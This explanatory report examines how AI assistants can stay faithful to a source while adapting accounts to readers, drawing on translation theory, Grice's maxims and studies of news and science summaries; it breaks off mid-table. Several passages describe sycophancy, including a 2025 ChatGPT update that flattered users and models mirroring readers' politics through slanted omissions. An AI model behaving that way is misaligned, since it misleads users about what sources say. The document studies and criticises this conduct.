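# How AI Assistants Represent a Source Faithfully While Adapting to the Reader

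## What does it mean to represent a source faithfully, and why can that conflict with serving the reader?

People often ask AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to explain texts such as news articles, scientific papers and speeches by politicians they dislike. In this report, the source is the text, argument or position the user wants explained, and the account is the assistant's summary, paraphrase or longer explanation of it. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well an account conveys the source's content and meaning, whether or not the source is right.

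The assistant also has to serve the reader. Tailoring an account means changing it to suit a particular reader's knowledge, needs, tastes or views, and much of it is helpful. For example, a nurse and a patient need different explanations of the same drug trial. But an account is nearly always shorter than its source, and readers may want to leave out something essential to what the source says. A reader who agrees with an argument may have no patience for its qualifications, while one who opposes it may want to hear little else. Either can come away pleased but misinformed about what the author argued, and a reader who wanted the account in order to skip the source will find it hard to notice.

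### Fidelity and factual accuracy

On October 9, 1903, *The New York Times* ran an editorial on the failure of Samuel Langley's flying machine, which had dropped into the Potomac River two days earlier. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* reprints the editorial's reasoning. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years of evolution to fly easily, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, then "it might be assumed" that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years to evolve a machine that really flies. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

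If a student asks an assistant what the editorial argued, a faithful account includes the million years. The claim is false, but the account is still good because fidelity to a source is separate from factual accuracy, which is whether a statement is true of the world. Softening the figure to "several decades" would bring the account closer to the history of aviation but further from the editorial. "The writer reckoned on a million years or more" is a true statement about the writer, but if the assistant gives the figure without attribution, the mistake becomes its own. Retelling the figure as a flat forecast would also be unfaithful, because the writer hedged it and meant it as a mocking extrapolation. The assistant can add that the Wrights flew that December, as long as the student can tell that the remark is not part of the editorial.

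An account can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary said the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Researchers disagreed then about whether such additions were faults. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them when they improved a summary, and gave summaries for a particular audience as one case where outside knowledge helps. But when their annotators checked summaries from several systems of the time, over 90% of the material added from outside the article was wrong.

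In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) have since defined the two standards precisely for answers that a grader compares with a reference text. An answer fails the faithfulness standard if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual standard only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails only the faithfulness standard. Both standards count a contradiction of the reference as an error, which is reasonable for quiz questions with reliable answer keys but not for the 1903 editorial, where a statement has to contradict the text to be true.

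### One column and three readers

Suppose a newspaper column urges a city to charge cars entering its centre. A content unit is one separable thing that a source says, such as a reason, a figure, a concession or a qualification, and this column has eight:

1. The city should charge cars that enter the centre.
2. Journeys would be shorter.
3. The air would be cleaner.
4. The charge would raise money for buses.
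5. The city's transport office forecasts that traffic will fall by 15%.
6. The benefit to the air is uncertain.
7. Some shops may lose trade in the first year.
8. Disabled drivers should be exempt.

Units 1 to 5 favour the charge. They contain a conclusion, three reasons and a forecast that the columnist takes from the transport office. Units 6 to 8 limit the case and are equally part of the columnist's position. The columnist wants a charge with an exemption and does not promise that the air will improve.

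Three users now ask an assistant what is in the column. One supports the charge and gets this:

> The columnist argues that the city should charge cars to enter the centre. There are three reasons: shorter journeys, cleaner air and money for buses. The transport office forecasts that traffic will fall by 15%.

A shopkeeper who opposes the charge gets this:

> The columnist wants the city to charge cars to enter the centre, partly to raise money for buses. The columnist concedes that some shops may lose trade in the first year and that the effect on air quality is uncertain. Disabled drivers should be exempt.

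And a twelve-year-old gets this:

> The writer thinks people should pay to drive into the middle of the city. The writer says trips would be quicker and the money would help pay for buses. Some shops might sell less in the first year, and disabled drivers shouldn't have to pay.

Every sentence in all three is true to the column, and each account keeps five of the eight units. Yet the supporter has met a proposal with no costs, and the shopkeeper has met one with hardly an argument behind it, from an author who seems half in doubt. If the two compared notes they might think they had read about different columns. The word for this is slant, a lean towards one side that comes from wording, emphasis or omission. Here omission does most of the work, with some help from the verb "concedes". The child's account has changed the columnist's language far more than the others and lost the forecast altogether,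 but it drops the promise of cleaner air together with the doubt about it, and the balance between the case and its limits survives fairly well. So the heaviest rewriting did the least damage. (Which changes an assistant may make, and which it may not, needs fuller treatment than one example allows.)

One longish sentence has room for everything, including the omitted points: the columnist wants to charge cars entering the centre, with disabled drivers exempt, because journeys would be shorter, buses would get money and the air might be cleaner, and cites an official forecast of 15% less traffic but warns that some shops may lose trade in the first year.

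Using only the author's exact words would not have prevented the slant either. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that even summaries made entirely of text copied from the source can alter its meaning.

### What an assistant is, and how it comes to suit its reader

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model, which they refine for use in post-training. They then combine one or more models with other components, such as a chat window and web access, into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. An assistant is also a system, which matters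 for fidelity because the system can give the model more than the column and the user's question.

Much of an assistant's manner comes from preference training, the part of post-training that uses judgements of which of two or more answers people, or models standing in for them, prefer. An early demonstration happened to be about summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with posts from the discussion site Reddit, in three steps:

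1. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better.
2. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjusted the summarising model so that its summaries scored highly with the reward model.

People preferred these summaries to those from much larger models, and even to those written by the people who wrote the posts. The researchers defined a better summary as one that more faithfully conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. They trained their raters to apply this standard and kept checking them against it. Raters and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

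Commercial assistants learn from a wider mix of signals, including some from users who have no training in judging fidelity. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

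That behaviour is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing or agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. Its frequency varies by topic. For its 2026 report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people sought such guidance. The classifier looked for things like a willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

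Agreement is the more obvious form of sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors a user's viewpoint in how it frames information. Their example is a model that describes a news article from a liberal or a conservative angle to match the user's politics, without endorsing those politics. The accounts of the column given to the supporter and the shopkeeper fit this description, though neither contains flattery or agreement. Jain and colleagues accept that when mirroring becomes excessive is partly a question of values. Not all personalisation is mirroring, either. A shopkeeper who asks how the charge would affect the shop should hear about lost trade first, but the shopkeeper above asked only what was in the column.

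To mirror a user's view, an assistant needs some evidence of it. That evidence comes from the reader profile, which consists of what the user has told the assistant, what the system has stored, and what the model infers from either. Users once had to supply most of this in each new conversation, but memory features now carry it over. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Google's Gemini app has a similar setting, on by default, for remembering details and preferences from past chats. Claude's memory is also on by default for individual users, but Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists politics and religious beliefs among the topics that Claude does not store unless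 the user asks it to.

This protects privacy but probably does less to prevent slant, because Claude's memory still holds a user's role and work by default. If an assistant has a record that someone has a shop in the city centre, it can guess what they think of a charge on cars without a note on their politics.

There are far too many accounts for people to check, so researchers use model judges, language models that grade the output of other models. They are faster and cheaper than human raters, but they need checking too. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. The judges repeated their own scores exactly for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but the correlation with human scores was only 0.275 for one and 0.340 for the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both judges were far weaker than the best models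 of 2026, so the low correlations may not carry over to those models, though they too can be consistently wrong.

A judge's verdict also depends on what it is told to assess. In most of the pairings of judge and answering model that Valjakka and colleagues tried, telling the judge to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to those of people grading for factual correctness. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a typical faithfulness instruction, in which the judge receives a document and one sentence from a summary of it. The sentence passes only if the document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. Paraphrase is allowed, and if the judge is in doubt, the sentence fails. A competent judge with that instruction would pass all three accounts of the column, because the two misleading ones mislead by what they leave out.

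### Four jobs in one request

Some of the conflict between representing a source faithfully and serving the reader comes from ambiguous requests. A user who pastes in the column and types "help me with this" might want any of four things.

Reporting the column means setting out what the columnist argued, and the report should be judged by its fidelity. Evaluating the column means judging whether a 15% fall in traffic is plausible and whether three reasons, one of them doubtful, are enough to support the conclusion. The standards here are factual accuracy and sound reasoning, and the assistant has to go beyond the text. Strengthening the column means building a better case for the charge than the columnist did, perhaps by dropping the point about air and adding figures from a city that already has a charge. The resulting argument may be excellent, but it is no longer the columnist's. Before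 a council meeting, the shopkeeper needs an argument against the column. A speech for that purpose can be as one-sided as the shopkeeper likes, provided that it answers what the columnist wrote.

All four are legitimate, and a user may want several in one answer. The harm comes when the assistant does one job and the user takes it for another. The shopkeeper's account above would make decent notes for a rebuttal, but the assistant presented it as a report. A supporter who asks for a summary and gets a strengthened version may credit the columnist with evidence the column never contained. An assistant that leaves the million years out of the 1903 editorial without saying so has evaluated the claim and hidden the result. Users' requests can also be ambiguous. "Explain why people support the charge" could mean the reasons supporters actually give or the best reasons anyone could give, and the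 two lists may have little in common.

Evaluating or rebutting a source depends on first reporting accurately what it says. If the shopkeeper tells the council that the columnist promised cleaner air and cannot prove it, anyone who has read the column can reply that the columnist called that benefit uncertain.

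## What may an assistant change for the reader, and what must it keep?

Translators had this problem long before AI assistants did. They owe the author an accurate version and the reader an intelligible one, and they have argued for centuries about which should take priority when the two conflict. But a translator normally renders the whole text, while an assistant leaves much of it out, so translation theory is a better guide to wording than to omission. The philosophy of language is more useful for deciding what to leave out.

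### Moving the reader or moving the author

The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher put the choice in its best-known form in a lecture to the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin, which Pym (1995) dates to 24 June 1813 in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*. In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, he says a translator can leave the author alone as far as possible and move the reader towards the author, or leave the reader alone and move the author. If the translator moves the reader, a Roman historian still sounds Roman and German readers have to make an effort, whereas if the translator moves the author, the historian writes as if he had grown up in Germany.

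Schleiermacher preferred the first. He thought language shapes thought, so a German Tacitus would have had different thoughts. Nobody can know what they would have been, so a translator who supplies them is making them up. He was just as wary of imitations, which try to affect new readers as the original affected its own. He said they achieve the same reaction by giving up the identity of the work.

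He also noticed that people translate within a single language. We do it when someone much like us, but with a different temperament, uses words that would carry a different weight if we said them. He set this case aside as too fleeting to need rules, but it is close to what an assistant does when it explains a newspaper column to a shopkeeper.

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, was much more willing to adapt a text for its readers. In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he distinguished two aims. Formal equivalence matches the form and content of the original as closely as possible. Dynamic equivalence tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had. When Paul tells the Christians of Rome to greet one another with a "holy kiss", a formal translation keeps the kiss and explains the custom in a footnote. J. B. Phillips's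 dynamic translation changes this to "a hearty handshake all around". Nida also accepted changing "white as snow" to "white as egret feathers" for people who do not know snow.

But Nida, a leading advocate of adaptation, also set limits on it. A dynamic translation "must clearly reflect the meaning and intent of the source", including any sarcasm or irony. He objected to turning "demon possessed" into "mentally distressed" because that replaces what the author believed with what the reader believes, whereas egret feathers only replace a comparison the reader cannot picture. Paul also wrote that nature itself teaches that long hair dishonours a man. This baffled the Jivaro of Ecuador, whose men generally let their hair grow while the women cut theirs. Although the verse contradicted their way of life, Nida suggested leaving it unchanged and adding a footnote about the difference in custom.

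Nida's idea of an equivalent response is harder to apply to an argument. Some readers agree with the column about charging cars and others are angered by it, so there is no single response to reproduce. An account that made the shopkeeper feel what the columnist's admirers feel would be persuasion. The assistant can aim for the same understanding and leave the response to the reader. Peter Newmark, another translation theorist, thought Nida put readers too far ahead of the author. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) reports that Newmark wanted "expressive texts" translated faithfully even if readers could not follow them. That may suit a poem, but someone who asks what a newspaper column says needs to understand the answer.

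Lawrence Venuti's *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995) criticises fluent translations for seeming transparent, so that readers feel they have the author in front of them and forget that somebody else chose every word. Venuti told Lauren Cerand in *The PEN Ten with Lawrence Venuti* that he is not against readable translations. He objects partly because fluency hides how far the translator has assimilated the text to its new readers. The same criticism applies to assistants, because a smooth paragraph that begins "The columnist argues" shows no trace of the choices behind it. Venuti also told Edwards and Van Dyck, in *Editing Translation Studies*, that translation machines pick the most frequent and therefore most familiar wording. If assistants do the same when they summarise, they may make an unusual argument sound like a common one.

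### How true sentences mislead

The slanted accounts of the column contained no false sentences. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how that is possible in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He started from the assumption that people in a conversation cooperate and that listeners count on it. Cooperation, for Grice, meant following four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
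- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative, and assumes the speaker intended that meaning too. Grice called this further meaning an implicature. In his example, a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know more than this and must know that the employer wants to hear it, so the employer concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

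The teacher means the employer to see this. But Grice pointed out that a speaker can also break a maxim quietly, and is then liable to mislead. The supporter of the charge, who got an account with no drawbacks in it, would reason like this:

1. I asked what is in the column.
2. A helpful answer would include any important drawback the columnist mentions.
3. This answer includes none.
4. So the columnist mentions none.

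That conclusion is false, though the supporter has reasoned sensibly. The shopkeeper makes the same mistake about the benefits, assuming that if the columnist had a better argument than money for buses, the assistant would have mentioned it.

The maxim of Quantity also requires speakers to say no more than the exchange needs. A summary may therefore leave things out, provided the omissions don't give the reader a false belief about the source. Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. For example, "These are the reasons in favour; the columnist also discusses costs" blocks step 4. The supporter then knows there are costs to ask about, even without learning what they are. The added words also show that the assistant has chosen what to include. Venuti wanted translators to be visible in the same way.

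### What can change and what should not

Vocabulary, order, length, examples and background can usually change. Each can also carry slant, as these changes to the column show.

| Feature | A harmless change | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Pay to drive into the middle of the city", for a child | "A new tax on motorists" |
| Order | The exemption first, for a disabled driver who asks about it | The lost trade first, as if it were the columnist's main point |
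| Length | One sentence that covers both the case and its limits | One sentence that has room only for the case |
| Examples | A quicker trip to school | A bankrupt shop, when the column predicts only lost trade |
| Background | A marked note on how such charges work | Results from another city, presented as the columnist's evidence |

An assistant should keep the conclusion, the reasons, the attribution, the degree of confidence and any necessary qualifications. The columnist says the city should charge cars, so writing that it should consider charging them would understate the conclusion. Adding lower carbon emissions to the reasons would credit the columnist with an argument that isn't in the column, even if it is a good one. The 15% figure is the transport office's forecast, so "traffic will fall by 15%" omits the attribution and overstates the confidence.

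An assistant must keep a qualification if leaving it out would make the account claim more than the source does. It must keep the doubt about air quality in any account that promises cleaner air, but it can leave out both the promise and the doubt, as in the child's account. It must keep the exemption for disabled drivers in almost every account, because a charge without it is a different proposal. The supporter's account was wrong by this standard, as well as unbalanced, because it promised cleaner air without the doubt and proposed a charge without the exemption.

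These rules govern what an account may say about the content units it includes, but they don't require it to include every reason. It is harder to decide which units to include and how much weight to give them, because every summary leaves some out.

In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite fact-checks for individual readers. The model could change the organisation, emphasis, detail and wording, but had to preserve the verdict, the factual claims, the attributions and the necessary qualifications. Versions could use different evidence, provided that each used enough to support the verdict. Changing the emphasis is more defensible for a fact-check, where the verdict is fixed in advance, than for the column, where the balance between benefits and costs is part of what the columnist thinks.

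Their own examples show how easily a change of emphasis becomes an omission. One fact-check confirms that a photograph shows a zebra born with dots instead of stripes. The versions for two imaginary readers with high scores for open-minded thinking attribute the diagnosis, a pigment condition, to a named biologist and explain the limits of the evidence. The version for a reader with a low score, the one least inclined to weigh evidence, states the diagnosis as fact and leaves out both the biologist and the limits. The stakes are low here, but by the researchers' own rule, this version should have kept the attribution.

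Readers' preferences also can't determine what to include. Wen and colleagues had three models play the readers, though real readers may choose differently. The models chose Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites over the original explanations in 83% to 86% of comparisons, depending on which model played the reader, but only 83% of Claude's rewrites passed the fidelity check. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites passed 99% of the time, but two of the three models chose them over the originals less often than they chose Claude's.

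A workable rule is to choose what to include based on the reader's question, not the reader's opinion. A supporter of the charge and a shopkeeper who both ask what the column says about shops should get the same answer. When the reader asks only what the column says, the best guide is the column's own emphasis. If the columnist spends six paragraphs on journeys and one line on shops, the account should keep roughly that proportion. The account may then favour the charge, but that slant comes from the columnist and is part of what the reader asked about.

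Venuti would object to sorting features into fixed and changeable. "The invariant is a hoax," he told Peter Constantine in *Translating Full Throttle* (2017). He says any text supports conflicting interpretations and every translation varies its form, meaning and effect, although this does not mean "anything goes". He has a point even about a newspaper column, since two careful readers could disagree about whether the columnist cares more about journeys or buses, and an account that picks one is interpreting. But they would agree on who made the forecast and whether disabled drivers would pay, so an assistant can keep those things fixed without a theory of meaning. Where careful readers differ, it can leave the question open or say that it is offering one reading.

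### Three tests

An assistant can test its account of the column by asking whether the columnist might have written it for this reader. Schleiermacher proposed a similar test for translation. He said a translation from Latin into German is perfect in its way if the author, knowing German as well as the translator knew Latin, would have translated the work the same way. The columnist could well explain the charge to a twelve-year-old in the words of the child's account, but would ask why the shopkeeper's account left out the shorter journeys.

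Authors are unreliable judges, though, because some disown fair summaries and others accept unfair ones that flatter them. By Christmas 1903, the writer of the *New York Times* editorial might have been glad to see the million years left out. The columnist may like the supporter's account, which makes the case look cleaner than the column did. It helps to count an objection only if the author can point to words in the text that the account gets wrong or omits. This rules out objections that come only from embarrassment, but it doesn't help with flattering accounts, since the author has no objection to them.

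**Would two readers with opposite views agree on what the column claims?** Suppose the supporter and the shopkeeper have each read their own account. If asked whether the columnist expects cleaner air, the supporter would say yes, and the shopkeeper would say the columnist isn't sure. Only the shopkeeper would know whether anyone would be exempt. They could have given the same answers if both had read the one-sentence account in the previous section, which included the exemption and said only that the air "might" be cleaner.

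Someone also has to check the readers' answers against the column, because if both accounts said that traffic would halve, both readers would agree and both would be wrong. Readers of faithful accounts may disagree because they asked for different things. A disabled driver who wants to know whether she would have to pay needs only the exemption, and a bus manager may need only the part about buses. Neither could say what the whole column claims, so the fair comparison is between readers who asked the same question. People with strong views may misread even a good account, so it helps to ask the same questions of people who read the column itself. If they disagree just as much, the account is probably not the cause.

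**Would the reader object if they knew what was left out and why?** A child probably wouldn't mind that the assistant dropped the forecast because percentages are hard to picture. But a shopkeeper would probably object if the assistant left out the shorter journeys because shopkeepers tend to oppose such charges. The reason matters as much as the omission, so leaving out the journeys would have been unremarkable if the shopkeeper had asked only about risks to trade.

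This test works least well for the readers who most need it. The supporter may be glad not to have heard about the shops, and the columnist isn't there to object. Other readers will ask for two sentences and then object to any omission. The test also depends on knowing why the model dropped a unit, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

The supporter's account could pass both the author's test and the reader's, since the author and the reader both have reason to like it. Only comparing it with the account given to a reader on the other side is sure to expose it. If an assistant's developers could run just one of the three tests, they should run that comparison and check the answers against the source.

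### The case for adapting more

An account that nobody reads or understands conveys nothing, however complete it is. Nida (1964), in *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, went further and argued that accuracy is meaningless apart from what the intended readers take in, so a version that is accurate for one group may be inaccurate for another. He thought that overly literal translations did more damage than overly free ones because hardly anyone would use something so laborious to read.

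The same could be said of assistants. On this view, an account that covers most of the column and gets read is better than a complete one that doesn't. A twelve-year-old who stops reading at "15%" will not find out about the shops either. A shopkeeper who meets three arguments for the charge in the first line may stop reading, but might carry on to the arguments if the account first says that the columnist admits some shops may lose trade.

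Much of that is right. It justifies a free hand with wording, order and examples, and it justifies leaving things out, though experiments have to show how much simplification costs in practice. But it does not justify changing what the reader will think the columnist said. The shopkeeper in the previous section could have understood every word of the account and still come away with the wrong idea of the column. Opening with the lost trade is fine if the arguments follow. Leaving them out because the shopkeeper would not enjoy them defeats the purpose of keeping the shopkeeper reading. (A user who knowingly asks for a one-sided version is another matter.)

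Nida himself held that a translator could care so much about readers' responses as to be unfaithful to the message, and that such versions might be the more dangerous kind if the translator hid the "slanting" well. He was somewhat reassured that translators usually make these mistakes knowingly, and so make fewer of them. That reassurance doesn't extend to assistants, because a model that has learned from users' ratings can slant an account without anyone having decided that it should.

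When space is very limited, the assistant can drop a benefit along with the doubt about it, keep the exemption, and add a line short enough for an impatient reader, such as "The column also gives other reasons for the charge and mentions a possible cost to shops."

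## What do assistants change in a source when they know nothing about the reader?

When an assistant gives a shopkeeper a lopsided account of the column, it may have tailored the account to what shopkeepers supposedly like to hear. Or it might have written much the same account for any reader, because models change sources in consistent ways when they summarise. To tell these apart, researchers first need to know how the assistant changes a source when it has no information about the reader, since only changes beyond that baseline can count as tailoring.

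### An audit of 41,331 news summaries

The largest baseline comes from the summary features in web browsers. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Chrome, which uses Gemini, Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot, and Perplexity's Comet on 13,777 political articles. The articles were published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 US outlets, of which five leaned left, five leaned right and five were centrist. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, ran the default summary function and started a fresh conversation for the next article, so nothing carried over. This produced 41,331 summaries.

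GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. The outlet's politics made no significant difference to accuracy. In a sample of 880 sentences, GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels 94% of the time.

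The researchers also read those 880 sentences to see what had gone wrong in the 163 faulty ones. Only nine contained a made-up claim. The most common fault, with 51 cases, was misattribution, often because the summary had combined two speakers in one sentence. In one article, a rights advocate expected about 200 immigration agents to start sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials said only that they expected sweeps in several cities. A summary credited the whole forecast to "rights advocates and local officials". Errors like this are more serious than they look in a tally, because they can make one advocate's estimate appear official.

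Overstatement was common too. One summary said that Donald Trump had made no attempts at reconciliation with Nikki Haley, when the article said he had made few. Some of the faults were harmless, though. Nineteen sentences added accurate background, such as that two stock indices in the article were Indian. One "contradiction" corrected the title of a book by Anthony Fauci, which the article had gotten wrong. The correction made the summary more accurate than its source but less faithful to it.

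### Softer than the source

The summaries also toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any, and added anger to only 2.3% of those that didn't. They reduced the political slant of 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of neutral articles got neutral summaries.

Some of this may be noise in the ratings, most of which came from GPT-5.2. It agreed with a human annotator about anger in 80% of a small sample, and if it wrongly labels an article angry but labels the summary correctly, the summary will seem to have removed anger. The overall totals avoid this problem, and they still show a large drop in anger. By GPT-5.2's ratings, 59.5% of the articles expressed some anger, compared with 40.6% of Comet's summaries, 33.3% of Chrome's and 20.2% of Edge's. Political slant fell less. Neutral texts made up 60.8% of the articles and 74.8% of Edge's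 summaries, but only 62.7% of Comet's, so Comet added nearly as much slant as it removed.

The summaries were generally calmer than the articles, except when it came to fear. They reduced it in 21.2% of fearful articles but introduced it in 11.7% of the others, mostly by cutting context and hedges. For example, MSNBC spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend" cheques, with quotes from both sides, and the summaries opened with a blunt statement that it almost certainly wouldn't happen. Another article began with the news that a fire was under control, then explained where it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, which was accurate but more alarming.

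The softening also differed by party. The summaries toned down 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. The figures for Democrats were 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They found that favourable articles often relied on framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Hostile articles tended to make specific criticisms, which a summary has to report.

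That alone would predict a similar gap for Democrats, but there was almost none. The researchers argue that articles against Republicans tend to be about nothing else, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans, so a summary can play it down. The ratings fit this reasonably well, since 27% of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

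This is plausible, but it can't explain why the browsers differed, since all three summarised the same articles. Edge softened 53% of the pro-Republican articles and Comet 31%. In one case, Comet reported that an article called it misleading to blame Trump, whereas Edge said the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. Edge also introduced its summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles, compared with 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may well be biased here.

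An outlet's reputation may also influence the summaries. They softened 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, but 42% of those in centrist outlets. When they gave a slant to a neutral article from a partisan outlet, it was nearly always the outlet's own. A summary may therefore make a columnist who disagrees with their newspaper sound more like the paper, although the articles could also have differed in ways the ratings missed. The browsers consistently declined to summarise Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and ZeroHedge, a financial blog, so the researchers left both out of the audit.

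Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi (2026) studied chatbots outside the browser in *What Stays and What Goes*. According to Xia and colleagues, the study found that summaries reduced the ideological bias of news but differed between liberal and conservative outlets.

Models change the tone of other texts as well. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini, all already old or small. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Softening describes the interview results less well, because the summaries lost a negative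 tone only slightly more often than they gained one.

### Is a calm account of an angry article unfaithful?

Assistants have good reason to make a source's wording calmer. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that partisan news makes people more hostile to the other side, and that relentless negativity drives some people away from news altogether. Someone who wants to know what a council decided loses nothing if the assistant changes "slams" to "criticises".

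But tone also carries information. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a journalist's emphasis and emotional language can show how urgent or important an event is, and can make the journalist's bias easier to see. A calm summary of an angry article hides that bias and may make the outlet seem more even-handed than it is. The summaries were also more impersonal than the source for 72.7% of the articles with a personal tone. That may improve a news report, but it makes an essay about the writer's own life much weaker.

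An assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the anger instead of imitating or deleting it. Suppose our columnist had called the city's traffic a disgrace and the council cowards for putting up with it. "The columnist criticises the council's traffic policy" is true but far too weak. "The columnist is furious with the council and calls its members cowards" is calm and still makes the columnist's mood clear. Even Nida, who was willing to replace snow with egret feathers, wanted translators to keep the author's sarcasm.

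So a summary can use neutral wording as long as it doesn't make the source seem neutral too. Edge's summary of the article about Trump did this by turning the answer the article argued for into a question, which changed the conclusion as well as the tone.

The audit can't show how often that happens. GPT-5.2 rated ideological slant under instructions to ignore views that a text merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. A summary containing "the writer argues that taxes are far too high" describes a view, so it could count as neutral while conveying the writer's position exactly. The reduction in slant therefore probably comes partly from good attribution and partly from lost content. To separate the two, someone would have to ask readers of the summaries what the author thinks and how strongly, then check their answers against the article.

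### Broader than the science

Summaries of scientific papers often do the opposite and make the source's claims stronger. Suppose a paper reports that 60% of patients who took a drug in a trial slept better. "The drug improves sleep" drops the number and turns a past result into a general claim. "Doctors should offer the drug" adds a recommendation that the researchers may have deliberately avoided.

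Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They tested four older models in 2024 and six newer ones in March 2025. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. For each model, they compared how often the summaries and the originals contained a broad conclusion.

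The excess was 45–60% for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73% for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 26–67% for DeepSeek, depending on the texts and the instructions. For the Claude models it ranged from −1% to 20%, so in at least one test their summaries were slightly more cautious than the originals. The short summaries that specialists write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, were not significantly broader than the articles they covered. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

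Instructions to avoid inaccuracies raised ChatGPT-4o's excess on medical abstracts from 45% to 60%, and GPT-3.5's from 14% to 26%. Setting the randomness of a model's output to its minimum helped a lot, but people using an ordinary chat window usually can't change that setting.

The standard is strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as broadening the claim, though many readers wouldn't notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements can help people understand complicated findings, and they measured departures from the text without judging whether the broader claim was justified. But the most frequent change was dropping a quantity, as when "60% of patients" becomes "patients", and that is harder to excuse. A patient who reads the summary can't tell whether the drug helped nearly everyone or a little over half.

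Newer models have since replaced all ten, but they may not do better, because the newer models in this study tended to do worse than the older ones.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reached a much gloomier conclusion than the browser audit. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The work took place in June and July 2025 and covered more than 3,000 answers, according to the project's toolkit by the EBU and BBC. ASIS International reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 20% had major accuracy problems. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31% had serious sourcing problems,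 and 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues.

These numbers don't contradict the browser audit, because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it counted | Task | Systems and date | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
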